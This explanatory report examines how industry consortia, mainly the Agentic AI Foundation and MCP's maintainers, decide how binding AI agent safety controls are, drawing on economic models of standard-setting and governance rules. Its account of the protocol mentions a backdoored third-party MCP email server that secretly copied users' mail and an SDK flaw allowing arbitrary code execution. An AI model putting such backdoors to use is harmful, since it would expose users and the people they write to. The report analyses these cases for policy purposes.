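# How Industry Consortia Decide Which AI Agent Safety Controls Become Standard

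## What are agent safety controls, and who writes the standards that contain them?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to carry out a task. It may search a company's files, send email, run code or change database records, and each of these requires a connection to software that somebody else wrote. An agent protocol is a shared set of rules for how agents exchange messages with tools, users or other agents. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024. Five months later, Google released Agent2Agent (A2A), which links agents to each other.

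A safety control is a feature that limits, checks or records what an agent does. Any company can build such controls into its own product, but they work between different companies' products only as far as the shared protocol supports them. A tool cannot check a permission, for example, if the agent's software has no agreed way to send it. The people who write the protocol therefore largely decide which controls can work across companies, and most of them work for companies that compete with one another. Do such groups agree on strong controls, or on the least that every member will accept?

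### One tool call through MCP

An MCP exchange involves three pieces of software. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a code editor, and it connects to the AI model. The host runs one or more clients, each of which exchanges messages with exactly one server. The server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own computer or elsewhere on the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. It also lists a design principle that servers "should be extremely easy to build". The two choices are linked, because the host's developer has to do whatever work the server's developer doesn't.

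Suppose a user asks an assistant to remove duplicate customer records from a company database. The client requests a list of tools from the database server, and the server returns each tool's name, description and input format. The host passes these to the model. The model selects a tool, say one that runs database queries, and fills in the query. The client sends the call, the server runs the query, and the result goes back to the model, which may then make another call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the loop can run without the user choosing any tools. Seven kinds of safety control can act on this loop.

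The time to verify a tool's origin is when somebody installs the server, before the first message. The model relies on descriptions written by the server's developer, who could lie, so the *Tools* rules require a client to distrust a tool's annotations (the server's notes on how the tool behaves) unless they come from a trusted server. That rule doesn't say how the client can tell which servers to trust. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes an unofficial server for the email service Postmark. After it had gained users' trust over 15 versions, a backdoor appeared that copied their email to an outside address. An origin check would have shown that Postmark had not published the server, but it would not have caught the same change by an official publisher.

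Authentication and scoped authorization take effect when the client connects. If a remote server restricts access, it answers any request that lacks credentials with error code 401 and directs the client to an authorization server, which signs users in. Once the user signs in and approves the connection, the client receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. MCP takes this procedure from OAuth, a family of internet standards that let a person authorize one program to act for them in another without sharing a password.

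Authentication identifies the caller, and authorization determines what the caller may do. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) divides permissions into scopes such as "files:read". If the assistant's token covers only reading and the query would delete rows, the server can return a 403 error that names the missing scope, and the client can ask the user for a broader token. Each token is also valid for only one server, so a malicious server cannot use a token it receives to access another. Servers on the user's own machine do not use this scheme and instead read their credentials from the computer's settings.

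A person can approve an agent's action at two points. The host can show the user the proposed query before the client sends it, which works for any tool. Or the server can stop midway and return a question, and the client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. In the July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase gave a query that would delete data as an example of where such a pause helps. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) reported in November that this feature, which MCP calls elicitation, had become generally available in the company's Claude apps. The approver can be someone other than the agent's user. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes how an administrator can authorise a server once for everyone in an organisation.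 This authorisation covers only the connection, so deleting customer records would still need separate approval.

Sandboxing confines a running server to the files and network addresses it needs, which limits the damage a faulty or hostile tool can do. It matters most for local servers, which the host starts as ordinary programs on the user's computer. In April 2026, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the security firm OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software development kits (SDKs, the ready-made code developers use to build clients and servers) passed the launch command in a client's configuration to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who could alter the configuration could therefore run any code. Anthropic replied that MCP's design treats the configuration as trusted and that the host's developer is responsible for safeguards.

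Logging can happen at every point on the path. It would show afterwards which query deleted the customer records and who had approved it, but it would not prevent the deletion. Its value depends on whether different companies' logs are compatible, which a protocol can help with. The notes on the release candidate of the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describe fixed names for trace data that let an operator follow one call from the host through the client and server to whatever the server then calls.

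Cancellation stops a call that is under way, and revocation withdraws a permission so that later calls fail. A client can set a time limit on each call. For a long job, according to the explanatory post *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, the server can return a handle that the client can later use to cancel the task. Revocation works through the token. Once the token is invalid or expired, the server must return a 401 error. Neither control restores rows that a query has already deleted.

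A2A connects an agent to other agents instead of to tools. An agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent, perhaps from a different company, reads the card and sends the first agent a task (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

### How firmly a standard holds a control

A specification can include all of these controls without requiring anyone to use them. Whether a control is required depends on whether the specification uses MUST, SHOULD or MAY for it. Model Context Protocol (2025) takes the definitions of these words from BCP 14, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocols. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation, which a developer may set aside for a valid reason after weighing the consequences. MAY, or OPTIONAL, marks a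 free choice.

Only the capitalized words have this force. Bucknall and colleagues quote the MCP specification's sentence "users must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", but its "must" is lowercase and has only its everyday meaning. The capitalized rule, that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, is softer. The first version, Model Context Protocol (2024), already had that wording.

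The table shows five levels of how binding a control can be in a standard. The example is a hypothetical rule that the user must confirm before an agent deletes data.

| Step | What the standard contains | The deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No message or rule for the control | The server has no agreed way to put a question to the user |
| Expressible | A format for it, marked MAY or OPTIONAL | The server can send the question, and the host is free to ignore it |
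| Recommended | A rule marked SHOULD | The host's developer may leave the question out for a good reason |
| Required | A rule marked MUST | A host that skips the question breaks the standard, but nobody checks |
| Required and tested | A rule marked MUST and a conformance test, which checks that a product does what the specification requires | A host that skips the question fails the test |

The scale measures the standard, not the products that use it. A company can ask for confirmation before every deletion even if the protocol has no rule about it, or ignore a requirement the protocol marks as MUST.

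Authorization in MCP is OPTIONAL, yet the *Authorization* page attaches more than twenty MUSTs to it. These bind only developers who choose to support authorization, so a developer who leaves it out breaks none of them. A requirement inside an optional part therefore leaves the control at "expressible" on the scale. The *Tools* page, by contrast, has a MUST for "proper access controls" on every server. But it does not define "proper", so a tester would have little to measure, and a MUST this vague can require less of a developer than a precise SHOULD.

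On this scale, a strong standard sets the controls that matter for the harm in question at "required" or, better, "required and tested". A weakest-common-denominator standard sets each control at the highest step that every company will accept. If one company would accept "required and tested", another "required" and a third only "recommended", the control is set at "recommended".

Under this definition, the weakest common denominator is strong if every participant will accept "required". The phrase describes how a group arrives at a standard, not how low the standard is. A SHOULD in the finished text does not prove that a reluctant company held the others back, because the writers may have had engineering reasons for it. A confirmation prompt, for example, makes sense before a deletion but very little before a weather lookup. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of what the participants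 wanted and who could refuse.

### Where standards come from

Bucknall and colleagues use Brad Biddle's classification, which separates three sources of standards. The first is a single company that writes and promotes its own specification, as Anthropic initially did with MCP. The second is a consortium, an industry-led group that writes standards without formal government recognition. One example is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which now hosts both MCP and A2A. The AAIF belongs to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source software, and reported 305 member organisations in October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The third is a formal standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has official recognition and works through national delegations.

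The classification fits some organizations only loosely. It counts the IETF as a consortium because governments have no formal role there. But the IETF has no members and any individual can take part, while AAIF members pay fees, and those in the highest fee tier have the most say.

Agent protocols have become standards through adoption, and none of the three can make a protocol the standard by declaring it one. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 host applications to 1,000 tools takes up to 10,000 separate connections, one for each pair. With one, each host and each tool needs a single implementation, for a total of 1,010. Every new tool then makes the protocol more useful to hosts, and every new host makes it more useful to toolmakers, which economists call a network effect. No law requires companies to join, and they may depart from the specification, but the further they depart,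 the less of the network they can reach. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that whoever defines the specification has considerable power over everyone else who builds on it, even without formal authority.

MCP and A2A travelled this road quickly. Bucknall and colleagues give these dates:

- November 2024: Anthropic releases MCP.
- March 2025: OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, begins to support MCP across its products.
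- April 2025: Google releases A2A.
- December 2025: Anthropic gives MCP to the newly founded AAIF.
- August 2026: A2A joins the AAIF.

MCP had more or less become the standard protocol for connecting agents to tools before the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) existed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it, according to the foundation's founding announcement (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025), in which Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, called it "the industry standard". No formal body had voted on it. The consortium took over a protocol that already had users, along with the requirements (MUSTs) and recommendations (SHOULDs) that Anthropic and the early contributors had written into it.

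Growth has since sped up. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, counted more than 700 million downloads of MCP's SDKs in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with more than 90 million in November 2025. Downloads don't reliably show how many developers use MCP, because automated systems download the same code again whenever they rebuild a program. But the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that use has grown too, with ChatGPT users making 98 times as many tool calls through MCP by August 2026 as in January.

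## What does economic theory predict when competitors write a standard together?

Growth like this gives each company a strong reason to use the protocol everyone else uses. The companies may still disagree about what the protocol should contain. A company that sells agents to banks may want a person to approve every payment, while one whose agents work overnight may want no approvals at all, but both lose if their protocols cannot connect. Economists have studied this mix of shared and opposing interests since the 1980s, mainly in telecommunications and computing. Their models leave out most of what is particular to AI agents, but they help show which facts about a consortium affect how strong its standards are.

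### A shared interest in agreeing and a private interest in winning

Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe the problem as a game between two companies that prefer different technologies. If each adopts its own favourite, their products do not work together and each gets a payoff of B. If both adopt the same technology, each gets C, which is larger than B, and the company whose favourite it is gets an extra D. With B at 2, C at 5 and D at 1, the payoffs are:

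| What the companies adopt | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt company 1's favourite | C + D = 6 | C = 5 |
| Both adopt company 2's favourite | C = 5 | C + D = 6 |
| Each adopts its own favourite | B = 2 | B = 2 |

Once both companies use the same technology, neither gains by switching back to its own favourite alone. Even the company whose favourite wasn't chosen would see its payoff drop from 5 to 2. A voluntary standard can therefore hold without anyone enforcing it. Simcoe (2013) explains in *Governing the Anti-commons* that a standards body's endorsement can be self-fulfilling when network effects are strong, because each developer follows it expecting others to do the same.

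That reasoning covers the features products need to connect, and many safety controls are not among them. For example, an assistant that skips a confirmation prompt can still call the same tools. Simcoe describes how standards bodies can add pressure through compliance tests and, where network effects are weaker, through certification programmes. Safety controls probably need this pressure more than message formats do.

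The size of D determines how hard the companies fight. If it is close to zero, they can settle the matter in a meeting. Farrell and Simcoe trace it to several sources, including patents, a head start in development and the cost of upgrading products already in use. Companies also argue over what the standard should cover. They like to standardise whatever complements their own technology and leave out the areas where they have an advantage. A company with an excellent permission system might therefore oppose a strong shared one, because the standard would give its rivals something it now sells. So opposition to a safety control is weak evidence that a company cares little about safety.

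### Holding out until the other side gives in

The game has two stable outcomes but does not describe how the companies reach one of them. Most standards bodies decide by consensus, which usually means broad agreement plus an effort to resolve objections, so a determined minority can delay a proposal for a long time. Companies rarely pay each other to withdraw objections, partly because they fear antitrust law, and some technical choices allow no compromise. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to concede.

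Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, model standard-setting with two sponsors, each of which knows the quality of its own proposal but not its rival's. Each chooses how long to hold out, and neither earns anything until one concedes. The winner then receives W times the quality of the winning proposal, and the loser receives L times that quality, where W is larger than L. The ratio (W − L)/L measures vested interest and equals 1 if the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

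Delay can select for the better proposal. A sponsor gains more from winning when its own proposal is good, but the quality of its proposal doesn't affect what it gets from conceding, which is a share of the value of the rival's proposal. The sponsor of the better proposal therefore has more to gain from waiting, and in the symmetric equilibrium (where both sponsors follow the same strategy) it always outlasts the other.

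The drawback is delay, which grows with vested interest. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.8. In the model, the fraction of the standard's value that survives the wait is (1 − 0.8²) raised to the power of the vested interest. If the winner gets twice what the loser gets, 36% survives. If the winner gets only a quarter more, 77% does. The delay destroys the most value when both proposals are good, which is also when the choice between them matters least. More frequent meetings would barely help, because the delay comes from bargaining, not from a shortage of meeting time.

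A neutral party can improve on this without knowing which proposal is better. It lets the sponsors hold out for a while, so that the weakest proposals drop out, and then picks at random from those left. The prospect of a random choice does not tempt a sponsor with a poor proposal to hang on, because it would rather have a share of a good standard than win with a bad one. The table applies Farrell and Simcoe's formulas to the same evenly spread qualities and shows the expected quality of the standard, discounted for the wait.

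| How the group chooses | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets four times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hold out until one side concedes | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Hold out, then a neutral party chooses at random | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Pick the better proposal at once (impossible in practice) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When vested interest is strong, the full war of attrition does worse than a coin toss. The neutral party does better than both in every column, but only slightly better than the coin toss when vested interest is strong. Farrell and Simcoe suggest three institutions that could act as the neutral party: a government agency with a deadline, independent members with a deciding vote, or a customer or platform owner large enough to start adoption without the committee.

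The model's favorable result on quality depends on assumptions that safety controls may not meet. It assumes that a sponsor's willingness to wait comes only from having a good proposal, but Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that large firms may win because they need a standard less urgently than small ones. It also defines quality as quality to the participants, and assumes that both sponsors prefer either proposal to having no standard. A company that would rather have no approval rule loses nothing by waiting, so its willingness to wait is not evidence of the merits of its position.

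Real committees can also settle a dispute by leaving the disputed point open. Farrell and Simcoe cite V.42, a modem standard whose negotiators ended a deadlock by including both rival protocols. The X.25 standard for data networks likewise contained incompatible options, because more than one system already had users. Marking a safety control OPTIONAL can be a similar compromise. Every company can accept the text, but their products may still differ on whether they include the control.

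### Evidence from the IETF

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) tests whether conflicting commercial interests slow down a real standards body. The study covers 2,601 drafts that 249 IETF working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was changing from a largely academic network to a commercial one. Simcoe measured conflict with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to .com or .net organisations in the year before a draft arrived. The reasoning is that companies have more to win or lose when a technology is close to market.

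Commercial groups could be slow for other reasons, such as harder technical problems. To account for this, Simcoe compared standards with the informational and experimental documents that the same groups publish. Both go through the same review, but only standards receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have much less reason to fight over the other documents. Relative to those documents, each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took. Other versions of the analysis gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months, compared with an average of 774 days from a standard's first draft to its last.

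Drafts with academic or non-profit authors faced a further delay of about five months on the same comparison. Simcoe attributes this to these authors having less to trade. A large company can license a patent or give way in one committee in return for support in another, while a university researcher usually works on one or two standards and has little else to offer. Safety researchers who join a consortium without a product may also have little to trade.

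Simcoe's study is good evidence that commercial conflict slows consensus, but it measured delay, not how strong the resulting standards were. The effect was clearest for application and transport protocols. For security protocols, the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Simcoe also found that later documents cited the slower standards more often, which could mean that long arguments produced better standards or, equally, that important standards attract both more argument and more citations.

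Unlike the war of attrition, Simcoe's own model lets companies win agreement by offering concessions, and the form of the concession affects the quality of the standard. A cheap patent licence leaves the design unchanged, but a technical compromise that gives every company part of what it wants may make the design worse. Changing a safety control from MUST to SHOULD to win over one member would be such a compromise. It would also make the committee faster, so a quick agreement doesn't prove that the standard is good.

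### Five firms and one control

In the models so far, companies choose between whole proposals, and any standard is better than none. But a safety control can also be stronger or weaker, and some companies may prefer an existing weak rule to any stronger one. The following example adds both points, using invented numbers.

Five firms are writing a rule on when an agent needs a person's approval. They want strengths of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale. A firm's payoff is v, the value of belonging to the network, minus the distance between the standard and the strength the firm wants. For example, if v is 4 and the standard is 5, the firm that wants 7 gets 4 − 2 = 2. A firm outside the network gets 0, and a firm that would get 0 either way stays in.

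| What happens otherwise | v | How the firms decide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | 4 | Unanimity | Between 5 and 6 |
| No network | Below 3.5 | Unanimity | No standard |
| No network | 4 | Majority | 5 |
| A protocol of strength 1 stays in universal use | 10 | Unanimity | At most 3 |
| A protocol of strength 1 stays in universal use | 10 | Majority | 5, if the outvoted firm complies |

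Suppose no protocol exists yet and the firms must agree unanimously. If v is 4, the firm that wants 2 will accept anything up to 6, because at 6 it does no worse than it would outside the network. The firm that wants 9 will accept nothing below 5. The others accept everything from 5 to 6, so the standard ends up in that range, at least three points above what the least willing firm wants. Unanimity also gives the strictest firm a veto, which here keeps the standard from falling below 5. If v drops below 3.5, no standard is acceptable to both the firm that wants 2 and the firm that wants 9, so the group agrees on nothing.

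Under majority rule the standard is 5, the strength the middle firm wants. Three firms would vote against anything stronger and three against anything weaker. Moving from unanimity to majority rule therefore makes very little difference when there is no protocol to fall back on.

Now suppose that all five firms already use a protocol of strength 1. The network must then be worth at least 8, or the firm that wants 9 would do better outside it, so the table sets v at 10. A firm that blocks a revision now keeps the existing protocol and stays in the network. The firm that wants 2 is one point away from the existing strength, so it will accept at most 3, which is also one point away. The network's value doesn't affect this choice, because the firm gets that value either way. The firms' preferences and voting rule are the same as before, and they gain more from being connected, but the strength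 they can agree on has fallen from at least 5 to at most 3.

A majority could still vote for 5. But the standard is voluntary, so the firm that wants 2 can keep running the old version if other products still connect to it. This example leaves aside questions about installed bases, such as how a weak protocol gets into universal use and whether later versions can cut off the old one.

A law changes the outcome by changing what a firm can fall back on. If v is again 4 and a legal minimum of 5 applies to every agent protocol, all five firms stay in the network, although the one that wants 9 barely does. At a minimum of 7, the firm that wants 2 would get −1, so it leaves. The highest minimum it will tolerate is 2 + v, which is 6 here. If v were 10, it would stay even with a minimum at the top of the scale. Although greater dependence on the network stops mattering inside the committee, it lets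 a regulator set a higher minimum, because firms would lose so much by leaving.

In *SSOs*, a review of research on standard-setting organisations, Gandal and Régibeau (2014) argue that because membership is voluntary, tighter rules are likely to lead more companies to stay out, especially patent holders. Their review deals with bodies whose members can charge royalties, but any voluntary consortium faces some version of the problem.

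The example assumes that the network keeps its value when a firm leaves and that firms know what they want and never bluff. It also includes only one control, so no firm can give way on approvals in return for better logging. Relaxing these assumptions would change the numbers, but the fallback, more than the vote alone, would still determine how strict the control is. Predicting the strength of a consortium's controls therefore requires knowing what its least willing member gets if the talks fail.

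### Harm to people who have no vote

Each of the five firms chooses its preferred strength by its own costs and benefits. Suppose that people outside the group lose 2 for every point by which the standard falls short of 10, and keep v at 10 so that no firm leaves. The majority still chooses 5, since nothing has changed for any firm, but 7 would be better for firms and outsiders taken together. If the standard moved from 5 to 7, three firms would lose 2 each and two would gain 2 each, a net loss of 2, while outsiders would gain 4. Moving from 7 to 9 would be worse overall, because the firms would lose a net 6 and outsiders would again gain only 4. A committee can therefore choose the standard that is best for its members as a group and still set it too low for society as a whole.

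Computer security has many examples of this gap. In *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review in *Science*, Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them is not the one who suffers from the failure. Their leading example is card fraud. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think their staff grew careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. Who paid for the fraud mattered more to safety than how much the banks spent on controls.

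Something similar can happen with agents. The backdoored email server described earlier exposed the people its users wrote to, who had no part in choosing the server or the protocol. Other harms fall on companies inside the network. A software company whose agent deletes a client's records may lose the client, so it has its own reasons to want a confirmation step. The gap between what firms want and what would be best overall should be small for confirmation steps and larger for controls that mainly protect outsiders.

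How much a common minimum helps depends on how one company's carelessness affects the rest. Anderson and Moore contrast a city under siege, which is only as safe as the worst-guarded stretch of its wall, with a war of attrition, in which everyone's efforts add up. In a simple model by the economist Hal Varian, adding participants makes a system more reliable when efforts add up and less reliable when the weakest effort decides the outcome. An agent connected to twenty servers is often closer to the weakest-effort case, since a single server that leaks the agent's data is enough to cause a breach. A required control helps in such cases because it raises the minimum, which the most careful companies cannot do alone.

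Anderson and Moore also observe that platform owners tend to neglect security while they compete for position, then add more than users need once they have won the market, to lock customers in. They neglect it early because they need other companies to make products for the platform, and security requirements make that work harder. MCP's principle that servers should be very easy to build fits the early part of this pattern, although good engineers might choose the same principle for its own sake.

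The other observation is that when a security technology works only if many people adopt it, everyone may wait for others to adopt it first, as happened with more secure versions of the internet's naming and routing protocols. SSH, which protects remote logins, and IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, avoided this problem because each company that installed them benefited immediately inside its own network.

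### The case for expecting efficient standards

In *Standard Setting Organizations and Standard Essential Patents*, Spulber (2016) reaches a much more favourable conclusion, that standards bodies choose efficient standards because voting power and market power offset each other. Qualcomm, a chip company with a large interest in patents on standards, helped fund the research. That is a reason to examine the assumptions closely, but not an objection to the argument.

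In the model, suppliers, producers, distributors and inventors first vote on a standard and then trade with one another under it. Larger groups have more votes but less market power, because their members compete with each other. If one group is scarce enough to limit output, it captures the extra value that a better standard creates, so it votes for that standard. Members of the plentiful groups capture none of that value and are indifferent. If no group limits output, everyone who earns a return earns the most under the efficient standard, so they all favour it. Payments made later in the market therefore substitute for side payments within the committee.

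Spulber extends the result to groups whose members disagree, for example because a standard suits one producer's factory and not another's. Trade moves money between groups but usually not within them, so each group's members no longer vote unanimously. A majority of each group still supports the efficient standard, because more of its members can do business under it. The result also holds under particular voting rules when inventors own patents that the standard requires. Spulber infers that the outcome can be efficient without final consumers taking part.

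How companies vote on a safety control depends on whether the harm from omitting it would lower the prices they can charge. It can when the victim is a paying customer who understands the risk. A business whose database an agent might damage can refuse to buy products without a confirmation step, and its suppliers will anticipate this when they vote. For such cases, Spulber's argument gives good reason not to assume that a consortium of sellers will ignore its buyers.

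Prices are a much weaker incentive for safety when buyers cannot judge it. Anderson and Moore describe software as a "market for lemons", after George Akerlof's analysis of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell secure software from insecure software will not pay extra for security, so sellers have little reason to provide it. Some victims are not customers, such as the recipients of email that an agent leaks. They buy nothing from the consortium's voting members, so their losses do not reach those members through sales. A standard can therefore be efficient for buyers and sellers while allowing serious harm to other people.

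The offset also requires market power and committee power to belong to different companies. Gandal and Régibeau observe that large patent holders and large users of a standard generally have more influence in standards bodies than small firms or consumers do, because they can commit more expertise and staff. If votes or influence follow size, the companies with market power also have committee power, and nothing offsets it. The Agentic AI Foundation gives its highest-paying members the most say, which is closer to this situation than to the one Spulber describes.

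### Three predictions

The models suggest that consortia will not always settle on weak controls, and give some idea of where weak controls should appear. For example, if members' commercial interests conflict over a control, it should take longer to agree on or end up optional or vague, while controls that nobody opposes should become requirements quickly. Meeting minutes and successive drafts can show whether this happens. The prediction would be wrong if fiercely disputed controls became precise, tested requirements as often as undisputed ones.

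Whom a control protects should also affect how widely companies adopt it. Authorization guards the data of the company that installs it, so it should arrive earlier and spread further than controls that mostly benefit outsiders, such as records that would let an injured third party trace what an agent did. The comparison has to account for cost, since a cheap control may spread widely whoever benefits from it.

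The last prediction, which comes from the five firms, is that a consortium that works by consensus will strengthen a weak protocol in small steps once it is in wide use. Large increases should follow events that change what the least willing members get if they don't agree, such as a new law, a major customer's refusal to buy, or an attack that makes the old version too damaging to keep. A sharp rise in required and tested controls without such an event would be strong evidence against the theory.

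## Who can decide, and who can block, in the bodies that write agent protocols?

Each of the five firms in the last example had a vote on the approval rule. Very few of the AAIF's 305 member organisations have a comparable vote over MCP. Eight people vote on what the MCP specification contains, and two of them can overrule the other six. AAIF members vote on other matters, mainly money and new projects. Whether a company can block a safety control therefore depends on both the AAIF's rules and MCP's own.

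### What membership of the foundation buys

The Agentic AI Foundation charges organisations already in the Linux Foundation $350,000 for platinum membership, $200,000 for gold, and between $5,000 and $75,000 for silver, depending on headcount. Associate members have no vote. The charter allows at most eight platinum members, and Bucknall and colleagues found that the same eight have held the places since launch: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. No other company can buy a platinum membership, and the foundation's membership page lists the tier as "Not Available".

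Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget, oversees outreach and considers new projects. Gold members share one seat, and silver members have none. The technical committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. It has eight seats, one for each platinum member. Anthropic's representative chairs it, and Microsoft's is co-chair. Anyone may watch its fortnightly meetings.

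These rules leave some large institutions with little formal say. The Agentic AI Foundation announced in October 2026 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, had joined as an associate member, which gives it no vote. The Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation joined as gold members and share one board seat with all other gold members.

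The charter also protects the companies that supplied the first projects. During a three-year "startup period", a platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new rules or policies, a higher platinum cap and the admission of further projects. Bucknall and colleagues say Anthropic, Block and OpenAI have this power. If the period began with the foundation's launch, any one of the three could block a proposal to give silver members a board seat until about the end of 2028, even if every other member supported it.

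The foundation says members have influence without a board seat. They can chair working groups and propose new ones, and the governing board has set up seven, including one on security and privacy and another on observability and traceability. A small security company can do useful drafting in these groups. But a working group's recommendation changes MCP only if MCP's maintainers adopt it, and paying the foundation doesn't make anyone a maintainer.

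### Who can change a requirement in MCP

MCP kept its own hierarchy when it moved to the AAIF. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, hold the top role for life. Six core maintainers rank below them. The leads also belong to the core group, which meets every two weeks to vote on Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), which propose major changes to the protocol. The table shows what each role allows under Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* and the project's governance rules.

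| Role | How a person gets it | Power over a security requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Contributes in any form | Reports problems, joins discussions, comments |
| Member | Two to three months of activity, an accepted contribution and sponsors | Submits changes to the specification's text |
| Maintainer | At least six months as a member, then approval by the core maintainers | Sponsors a proposal |
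| Core maintainer | Nomination by the core group and approval by the leads, or direct appointment by the leads | Votes on the proposal |
| Lead maintainer | Appointment by the remaining lead when one leaves | Vetoes any decision, appoints and removes core maintainers |

An outsider who wants a stronger rule can, for example, raise it on the authorization interest group's open calls, which are held every two weeks. A topic can become a working group if it has a written problem statement and rough consensus on a call. A person needs only the "member" role to lead a working group. But contributors, members and ordinary maintainers can't vote on the result.

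The leads are supposed to use their power only on contested governance questions or when the core group cannot decide. In Model Context Protocol, they are also expected to explain their reasons in public. But a lead acting alone can veto a decision or dismiss a core maintainer, and core maintainers know this when they vote against a lead on a security rule.

Changing the hierarchy is harder than changing the protocol. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) sets out the rule that only lead maintainers may propose amendments, which then need the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers. The stated aim was to avoid constant proposals to reorganise the project. The paper also considers electing new leads, but rejects this as disruptive and too slow when the project might need a leader quickly. The Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects must also approve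 amendments, so an outside body can block them but cannot propose its own.

Formally, none of these roles belongs to a company. Maintainers serve as individuals and must put the project ahead of their employer. Yet Bucknall and colleagues report that all the people leading MCP are employed by the AAIF's eight platinum members. Some people also hold positions in both organisations. One of MCP's leads chairs the AAIF's technical committee, a core maintainer is its co-chair, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the governing board. They can coordinate easily, but an outsider who appeals from MCP to the foundation may meet the same people again.

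Bucknall and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest policy in the AAIF's arrangements. MCP has a narrow one, which bars a core maintainer from settling a dispute inside a working group if they share an employer with either side. The *Contributor Ladder* has no equivalent for votes on the specification, so a core maintainer may vote on a requirement that would cost their own employer money.

It is less clear who makes decisions for A2A. When the project joined the AAIF in August 2026, it promised neutral governance free of "single-vendor constraints", but it did not identify in its announcement who approves changes to the specification or how those people are chosen. Joining the foundation doesn't settle either question, because a project can keep its internal hierarchy when it joins, as MCP did.

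### How other bodies choose and remove their leaders

Linux Foundation projects normally charge tiered fees and guarantee seats to the largest payers. Bucknall and colleagues compare the AAIF with two other such projects, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation. The CNCF hosts Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation hosts a widely used toolkit for building AI models.

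| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | 8 | None | None |
| Board seats for gold members | 1 in total | 1 per 5 members, up to 3 | 1 per 3 members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 | 1 per 10 members, up to 3 |
| Who else chooses the main technical committee | Nobody | Users elect 2 of 11, project maintainers 1 | Gold members, and each project on the council |
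| Temporary veto for project contributors | Yes, for three years | No | No |

Gold members have much less board representation in the AAIF than they would under PyTorch's or the CNCF's rules. Eighteen organisations joined the AAIF as gold members in February, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and seven more joined in the quarter to October. These 25 share one board seat with any other gold members, whereas they would have eight seats under PyTorch's formula and three under the CNCF's.

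The CNCF also has a separate board for "end users", organisations that run the software but do not sell it, such as a bank whose agents handle customer accounts. A weak permission system would harm the bank directly, and the bank would have no product to protect, so its vote would partly offset the sellers' interests. People outside the network who are harmed by an agent would still have no vote in any of the three foundations.

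The projects inside these foundations also differ in how they are governed. Kubernetes contributors elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. In PyTorch, one lead maintainer makes final decisions, while in MCP two do. A super-majority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead maintainer, but MCP's core maintainers cannot remove theirs.

The IETF goes furthest in limiting its leaders, partly through a lottery. Each year it draws ten people at random from contributors who qualify, for instance by having attended three of the last five meetings. They form a nominating committee that appoints people to senior posts, including the steering group that gives final approval to standards. Most leaders serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF forms a second committee by the same random method, which can remove a leader mid-term by a three-quarters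 majority.

Ordinary IETF decisions require rough consensus, and a working group's chair must make sure that the group has addressed any objections. Any individual can therefore raise a concern that the group has to deal with.

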